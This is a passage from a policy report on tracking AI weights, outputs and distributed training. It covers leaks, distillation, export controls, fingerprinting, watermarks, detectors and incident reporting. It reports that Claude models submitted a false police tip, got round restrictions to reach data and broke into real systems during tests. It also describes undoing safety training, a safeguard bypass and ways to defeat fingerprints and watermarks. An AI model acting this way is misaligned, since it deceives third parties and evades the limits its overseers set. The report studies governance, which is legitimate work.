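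Running the copy takes more equipment than making it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K2 needs at least 13 of these chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. Based on the power use that Latif and colleagues measured, the two servers would draw about 17 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect.

### LLaMA and what followed

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan, as Vincent (2023) reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta could not stop the copying by shutting down one server. It sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to the weights, but these had little effect on the copies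 people already had.

Within two weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop, and a Stanford team had turned it into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. Meta had restricted access to LLaMA, but a few months later it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

Open-weight models have since spread very widely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Many were modified versions of other models, in family trees that the study could trace through several generations. Licences tended to become more permissive from one generation to the next, often in breach of the original developer's terms, which suggests that developers have little control over their models after release. Hugging Face is unusually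 easy to monitor because anyone can see what people upload and which model they say they started from, but nobody has a comparable list of the copies on private machines.

People can also remove a model's safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one chip and less than $200 to retrain Llama 2 so that it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. A government that persuaded a developer to add safeguards before publishing the weights could not be sure that the safeguards would stay in place.

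Many of the open-weight models now spreading are Chinese. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that their growing use abroad has alarmed officials in Washington. A ban could stop American cloud companies from offering Kimi K3 and careful businesses from using it, but it wouldn't remove the file from computers that already have it.

### The weight controls of January 2025

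The first American export control on weights was designed to work within these limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, except to users in a group of allied countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused to grant one.

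The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because there is little point in withholding a model when people can download a better one. Each new open-weight model could therefore have freed some closed models from control, and a foreign developer such as Moonshot could have narrowed the American rule just by publishing its weights.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also warned that a developer could escape the control by publishing the weights. Doing so would mean the developer gave up control of them too. The paper also said the rule might push countries outside the allied group towards open models, with China as the leading supplier.

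Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement staff not to enforce it. In May 2026 the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that month that the Commerce Department had only begun the process of repealing it, although people often describe it as already repealed.

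### Copying a capability without the file

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. In an early example, a Stanford team trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

The most detailed official account is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developer teams. They also allegedly sent requests through resellers known as "transfer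 stations", which hide a customer's location, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

An American provider can see every request it receives, but a question meant for distillation may look just like a customer's. Distillation is easier to recognise from a pattern of requests, so the agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum usage, and to compare records with one another. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would make the answers less useful for training but would harm any genuine customer suspected by mistake.

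The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks as a standard technique.

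The amount of text favours the narrower view, at least for pretraining. Ten billion tokens would be less than a tenth of a percent of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But a small amount of good data can matter a great deal in the later stages of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports two ways of improving the same mid-sized model. The model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained on 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's own stronger model. If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to about 4 billion tokens, which is roughly the scale that the agencies describe.

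However, DeepSeek had full access to its own model's reasoning, while American companies usually hide some of their models' reasoning. The experiment therefore shows how much distillation can do under good conditions, but it doesn't measure how much distillation helped any Chinese company.

The advisory's details also need some caution. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of both models, but the distillation dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI invites people to download and build on.

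The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and people were debating K3 by 28 July. Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks in between, so Moonshot had about a month at most to collect and use the data. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but probably not to build one.

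Chips seem to matter too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Distillation probably explains a good deal of how Chinese companies caught up in skills such as coding, but much less of how they trained the underlying models. Neither side has published results from training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would settle the question.

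### Two models withdrawn in a day

Fable 5 went offline because of an order from the American government. Anthropic had released it to the public alongside a restricted model, Mythos 5. This was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

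Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the weights of a model like this never leave the company's servers. Users send questions and receive answers, so the company can shut off access for all of them at once. R Street argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints and inventories with serial numbers. The episode partly supports this, because officials could not get the selective ban they had ordered, but they did get a complete one within hours from a company with a known address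 and strong reasons to comply. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people could have copied them before the letter arrived three days later.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

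Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order cut users off from two models but left the ability that worried the government available, since no American official could withdraw Kimi K2.7.

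The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

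Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether distillation could save the government's case. If users can extract a model's abilities by asking it questions, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay concludes that it probably does not, because export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out its source code. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the episode is better evidence of how a company responds to such a letter than of what a court would allow.

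The government gained more visibility into AI companies' models. Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt reports of serious misuse. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without a public order like the one Anthropic had received. But Washington's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, finished in August, reportedly excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

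### Making models legible by law

States have often had to create ways to identify what they wanted to control. Scott describes how rulers who wanted to tax and conscript people gave them fixed surnames, which many had never had. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) draws on this history to argue that governments should make AI models identifiable too. Cars have registration numbers, and medical devices and pesticides go on official registers, but the United States has no register of advanced models.

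Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, first proposed a registry in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. They would tell the government, in confidence, how many weights the model had, how much compute and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about. The models would not have to pass any test. The aim is to give officials enough information to decide later whether more rules are needed.

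Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and would face penalties if they didn't, much as employers do if they fail to check that someone may legally work. This would spread enforcement among thousands of companies that already keep records. It would also reach foreign developers, who would need to register their models to sell to anyone. The government would have an "off-switch", because customers would have to stop using a model if its registration was suspended.

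In June 2026 Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Under Hadfield's scheme, officials could suspend a model for a whole country without anyone knowing users' nationalities. But software would have to check the registration continually, perhaps at every customer request, and nobody has built such a system for AI models.

| Case | Would the register catch it? |
|---|---|
| A foreign model sold to local businesses | Yes, if they check |
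| A model that its developer uses only internally | No, because the duty begins with deployment |
| An open-weight model that a business downloads for its own use | Only if the law makes the business check |
| A stolen copy that a criminal runs | No |
| A registered model that someone has altered | Only if a test can detect the change |

Hadfield leaves the third case open and says that open-weight models are considerably smaller than GPT-4, the proposal's original benchmark. If size means training compute, this comparison is out of date, because the open-weight Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, more than most estimates for GPT-4.

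### China's filing system

China already requires registration, though more of services than of models. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. They must first pass a security assessment, a test that Hadfield's register would not include. The national standard for the assessment, issued in 2024, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

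The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. Applications that use a model someone else has already filed need only a simpler local registration, and the regulator counts them separately. These numbers suggest that a state can register an AI industry without halting it. Intermediaries help with enforcement, as in Hadfield's proposal. For example, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the rules took effect.

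China's generative AI rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, use it internally and publish the weights abroad without filing a service with regulators. The filing system controls what Chinese users can easily reach, which was the government's main aim, but officials learn much less from it about who holds copies of a model.

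### Fingerprinting a model

A register is of little use unless someone can tell whether a company is running the model it registered. Officials could easily identify an exact copy by recording a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, and calculating it again later. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so identifying a modified model requires testing how it behaves.

One way to identify a model is to ask it a few carefully chosen questions. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) could tell 42 versions of language models apart with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight exchanges. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked whether commercial services were running the Llama models they advertised. It compared their answers statistically with those from Meta's published weights, and 11 of the 31 services differed noticeably. Some had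 probably compressed the model to save money, which isn't necessarily dishonest, though customers would want to know. An inspector with a reference copy of the registered model could do the same test without entering a data centre.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes adding 24,576 of these prompt-reply pairs to a small Llama model without noticeably harming its performance, and many of them survived further training. With that many pairs, a developer could give each customer a differently marked copy and identify whose copy had leaked.

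A mark of this kind may have helped Mistral, a French developer, trace the leak of one of its models, which appeared online in January 2024, though the company could not get the model back. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the copy was watermarked and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

These methods work much less well against someone trying to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and another group of colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and got past all of them while keeping the models useful. Most earlier tests had covered only ordinary changes such as further training, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well fingerprinting would work against a thief who expects to be tested.

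Distillation is harder still to trace because the new model has entirely different weights, although a watermark in the original model's text can leave a detectable trace in a model trained on that text. All the behavioural tests also require the examiner to query the model, so they cannot detect a stolen copy that someone keeps on two servers and never offers to anyone else.

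## Model outputs: evidence from detection tests and incidents

A commercial model's answers pass through its provider's computers, so the provider can record each question, the answer and the account used. Once a user pastes an answer into an email, a product review or a form, its readers have no such record to check. Officials who want to know what AI is producing can ask a few companies for their records, or they can try to recognise AI output wherever it turns up, which is easier if the developer has marked it.

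### How a text watermark works

A language model picks each token partly at random, and a watermark biases those picks to form a pattern that only someone with a secret key can find. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version, in which software uses the key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change with every token, so readers don't notice the pattern. A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

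If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who knows nothing of the lists will write text that is about half green. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

*T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones, and *z* is how many standard deviations *G* is above the number expected by chance. The table assumes that the watermark raises the green share to 65%.

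| Text | Green tokens | *z* | Chance of unmarked text scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | 4.2 | Less than 1 in 50,000 |
| 200 tokens, half of them rewritten by a person | 115 | 2.1 | About 1 in 50 |
| 40 tokens, unedited | 26 | 1.9 | About 1 in 25 |

A detector with a 1-in-50 error rate on human texts would wrongly flag 20,000 of every million, so in practice the last two texts would go undetected. Editing weakens the watermark a little more than the table suggests, because changing one word also changes the lists for the next. The watermark is also weak where the model has only one sensible choice, as in a famous quotation or many lines of code.

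In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked text. The detector could still find the watermark at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but it needed an average of 800 tokens, or about 600 words. A rewritten comment would therefore be too short to trace, though a rewritten essay might be long enough.

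Watermarks of this kind are now widely used. Anthropic adds one to Claude's text, and United Nations University notes that Google's SynthID covers text, photos, audio and video. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, disputes critics' claim that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. She says quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after discussing it with the main providers (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). In Google's own comparison of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini answers, users rated the two about equally, which supports her view.

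A watermark can also appear in text that a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude may leave one after proofreading, formatting or translating someone's work. The watermark therefore shows only that text has passed through Claude. An official who took it as proof of machine authorship would be unfair to many people who write in a second language.

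### Records attached to images

For images, developers use two methods together. The first is a provenance record, usually in a format called C2PA or Content Credentials. The software that makes an image records which tool made it and when, adds a hash of the image, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the hash and signature, and will find a mismatch if someone has altered the image or the record.

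Content Credentials are strong evidence when they are present, but they are only data stored with the image, and a screenshot doesn't copy them. Many websites also discard such data when they compress an upload. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but that adoption was uneven.

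The second method hides a faint pattern in the pixels, which survives screenshots and compression much better but is less secure against deliberate removal. Shamshad and colleagues (2025), who won a competition to remove invisible image watermarks, erased 95.7% of them with little visible damage. People who run an open-weight model on their own machine may not need to remove a mark, because they control the software that would add it. Marks therefore work best for content from people with no reason to hide anything, which is still most of what appears online.

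### Detectors that work without a mark

Other detectors look for machine-like style and need no help from the developer. Early ones were unreliable. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 human-written English exam essays, and the detectors attributed an average of 61% of the essays to AI.

The best commercial detectors have improved much since. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on nearly 2,000 human passages, including news, reviews and CVs, and on AI versions of the same material. The open-source detector did poorly. The commercial detector Pangram was the only one that could wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of human passages without missing much AI text, and it still worked well on short passages and on text that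 other software had disguised. People can also learn to detect AI text. In a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, the majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

Even a false positive rate of 0.5% causes trouble when people wrote most of the texts. Suppose a ministry receives 100,000 comments on a planned law, 2,000 of them written by AI, and its detector finds 95% of those. It would correctly flag 1,900 AI comments but also wrongly flag 490 human ones, so about one in five flagged comments would be human.

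- AI comments flagged: 2,000 × 95% = 1,900
- Human comments flagged: 98,000 × 0.5% = 490

People would have written about a fifth of the flagged comments. The ministry could use these figures to estimate how much AI text it was getting, but it shouldn't reject a citizen's comment because it was flagged.

Light AI editing also makes it harder to classify text as human or AI-written. For *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Saha and Feizi had AI polish human writing to different degrees and ran about a dozen detectors on the results. The detectors often flagged text that AI had barely changed, and were poor at distinguishing light editing from heavy editing. Watermarks have the same weakness, because much of what people now write is partly AI's work, and the question of whether AI wrote it often has no yes-or-no answer.

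### Labelling duties in China and the EU

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible label on AI content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a number for the item. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. They mark content as AI-generated if they find the label, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they only detect signs of AI. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

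The big Chinese platforms introduced labelling tools by the deadline. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. That shows active enforcement and plenty of evasion, but outsiders don't know how much unlabelled material the censors missed.

The EU's equivalent is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) says that systems already on the market were given until 2 December to comply. Fines have the same upper limit as those for general-purpose models. Organisations that use the systems must tell people about deepfakes, and about AI text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it,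 according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code that combines signed records with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 companies have committed to the code, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, and users can't switch off Claude's mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists marks even for older models such as Claude Opus 3, though some settings make the text mark unreliable on them.

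This is a clear change from 2025, when Rijsbosch and colleagues' *Missing the Mark* found adequate watermarking in only 38% of 50 widely used image generators. But a commitment doesn't prove compliance, and the duty for older systems took effect only days ago, so it is too early to say how many smaller providers comply.

Officials also can't yet read most of the marks. In August, PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* noted that Anthropic had promised detection tools but not delivered them. The code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that common EU technical standards were still unfinished on 2 December. It describes Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, as the EU's first fully established national enforcement body.

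Claude's watermark carries no information about the user, and Uuk notes that nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a chat. European officials who want to know who produced something have to go to the provider's logs. An investigator can trace the number in a Chinese label to a provider's records and, since users in China register with their real identities, probably to a name.

### What providers find in their logs

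Misuse, like distillation, is easier to recognise from a pattern of requests than from a single request, and most published cases were found this way.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. They divided the work into innocent-looking tasks, and by Anthropic's estimate the AI did 80–90% of it. After noticing the activity in mid-September, the company spent ten days working out its extent, closing accounts and notifying victims and the authorities. An earlier Anthropic report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams or spread covert propaganda.

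AI companies' reports of misuse are good evidence that logs can expose it, but much weaker evidence of how common it is, because they include only what the companies caught and chose to publish. Outsiders can seldom check the details, and companies benefit from appearing vigilant. The companies' logs also do not cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

A government could demand the logs, but these contain some of the most private things people write. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Courts can already order companies to disclose such records. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations from people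 who had no part in the dispute.

It is hard to decide how readily a company should report users to the police. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June over messages about violence, and that employees had discussed alerting the police. The company had decided that the messages didn't show a credible and imminent threat. A lower threshold might have led to a warning, but it would also have sent the police the private conversations of a great many people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help, and some of them would have stopped asking for help as a result.

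A regulator could study trends in how people use AI without seeing anyone's messages. Anthropic has let outside researchers query its usage data through a tool the company runs itself. The researchers first tried their questions on a public set of chats, and Anthropic says it checked proposals for legal risk but didn't steer them towards flattering results. A regulator using this method would have to trust the company to run the search honestly. The EU's AI Office is moving in a similar direction. Uuk reports that the office has told developers how analysing a model's use can form part of their monitoring after release.

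### A false tip in Philadelphia

Some of the most important outputs are now actions, which an agent may take with nobody watching. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

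The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police had known nothing until then and called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the site's records after Anthropic told them.

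A watermark wouldn't have helped. Anthropic had not yet added one to Haiku 4.5, and the message was only about 33 words long, far below the 150 or so that the EU code's drafters had in mind. A police officer reading it would have had no reason to suspect that a machine wrote it, and only Anthropic had a record connecting the tip to Claude.

Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw or got round a restriction to reach data. It judged that the cases had little real-world effect, and notified each government agency involved. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

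### Deadlines that start at discovery

| Rule | First report due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer learns of its model's involvement |
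| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | When the provider becomes aware of the incident |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary. The AI Act itself requires developers of those models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

If these deadlines had applied in Philadelphia, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's and missed New York's by six days. But the false tip would probably not have counted under either state's law. California's law covers events such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A false statement to the police that hurts nobody is much less serious than these events.

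The strictest deadline in the table could have shortened the 81 days by about a week. Seventy-two of those days passed before that deadline would have started to run, and no deadline in the table limits how long a company may take to notice an incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a worse example than the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic says it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and nobody had realised that a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

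Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious. The company published the results on 9 September, so a large developer can evidently search that many transcripts within weeks. Lawmakers could require such searches at fixed intervals for agents with internet access, which would limit the part of the delay that reporting deadlines don't cover.

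The developer would still choose what to search and what to look for. While gathering files to share with METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic found the transcripts it had previously missed. Regular requests from someone outside the company may therefore speed up detection more than cutting a deadline from 15 days to three.

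## Training spread over many sites: demonstration runs and simulations

Satellite images, power meters and provider logs are most useful when a few known companies run AI at large, known sites. Each reveals less if developers train one model across many smaller sites. How much less depends on who owns the sites, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that policy debates often confuse two different cases.

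OpenAI used distributed training for GPT-4.5, and Google used it for Gemini 1.5. In each case, one company coordinated all the sites. In decentralised training, the computers belong to many independent parties and nobody is in overall charge. No project had fully achieved this when Kryś and colleagues wrote, because one organisation usually still assigned the work or one server combined the results.

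Large companies spread training out mainly to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts is easier to find across several counties or states than in one place. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Start-ups want to pool enough chips to compete with the large companies, and by mid-2025 they had raised about $145 million in venture capital for this.

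### Why training normally needs fast links

Chips in ordinary training need fast links because they exchange results after every batch. Links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits a second or more, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, over home connections:

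- One exchange: 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits a second ≈ 8 days
- Whole run: 235,000 exchanges × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The 2 allows for both sending and receiving.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It lets each site train alone for many steps before contacting the others. A basic version has four stages:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, *θ*.
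2. Site *r* trains alone on its own share of the data for *H* steps and ends with slightly different weights, *θ*ᵣ.
3. It sends the others its change, Δᵣ = *θ* − *θ*ᵣ.
4. All *R* sites average the changes and apply them: new *θ* = *θ* − *α* × (1/*R*) × Σ Δᵣ

If *α* is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. In the DiLoCo experiments, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold.

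Later methods also shrink each message. One of them, SparseLoCo, divides most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers. It sends only the 64 largest numbers in each block, using 2 bits for each number's rounded value and 12 for its position.

- Full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits
- Reduction: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146-fold

Each site records what it left out and adds most of it to the next message, so little information is permanently lost. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model trained over the internet, used this compression with 30 steps between exchanges. At those settings, communication for the DeepSeek-sized run would take a little over a year instead of 5,000 years.

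Training this way lowers the model's quality somewhat, because the sites' copies drift apart while they train alone. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI calculates that, if this trend held, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site. *SPICE* (2026) describes a newer method that limits the drop in quality by having each site exchange fewer numbers with more of the other sites.

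DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every site to have enough memory for the whole model. The start-up Pluralis Research instead gives each participant a few of the model's layers, and the participants pass intermediate results along a chain. This approach works better for larger models, because doubling the layers' width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which a computer can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. To train its model INTELLECT-2, the start-up Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 computers, which together used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the decentralised method may not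 have been the cause.

### What the runs have produced

The table compares three models trained over the internet with two trained in data centres. The MMLU scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures are based on the usual formula of six operations per weight per token.

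| Model | Trained over | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
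| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

*Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from the developer Covenant AI, describes Covenant-72B as the company's first large training run. Covenant AI coordinated it through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Anyone with a server of eight Nvidia B200s could join without asking permission. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and about 17 contributed to an average round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange results, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In the earlier INTELLECT-1 run, the figure was about 82%, with a model a seventh of the size.

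Strangers who earn rewards for computing have a reason to fake the work, so Covenant's software tested a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also checked that each participant's update helped more with the data assigned to them than with other data, which would expose anyone who had copied another participant's work. It then chose up to 20 of the best updates for each round.

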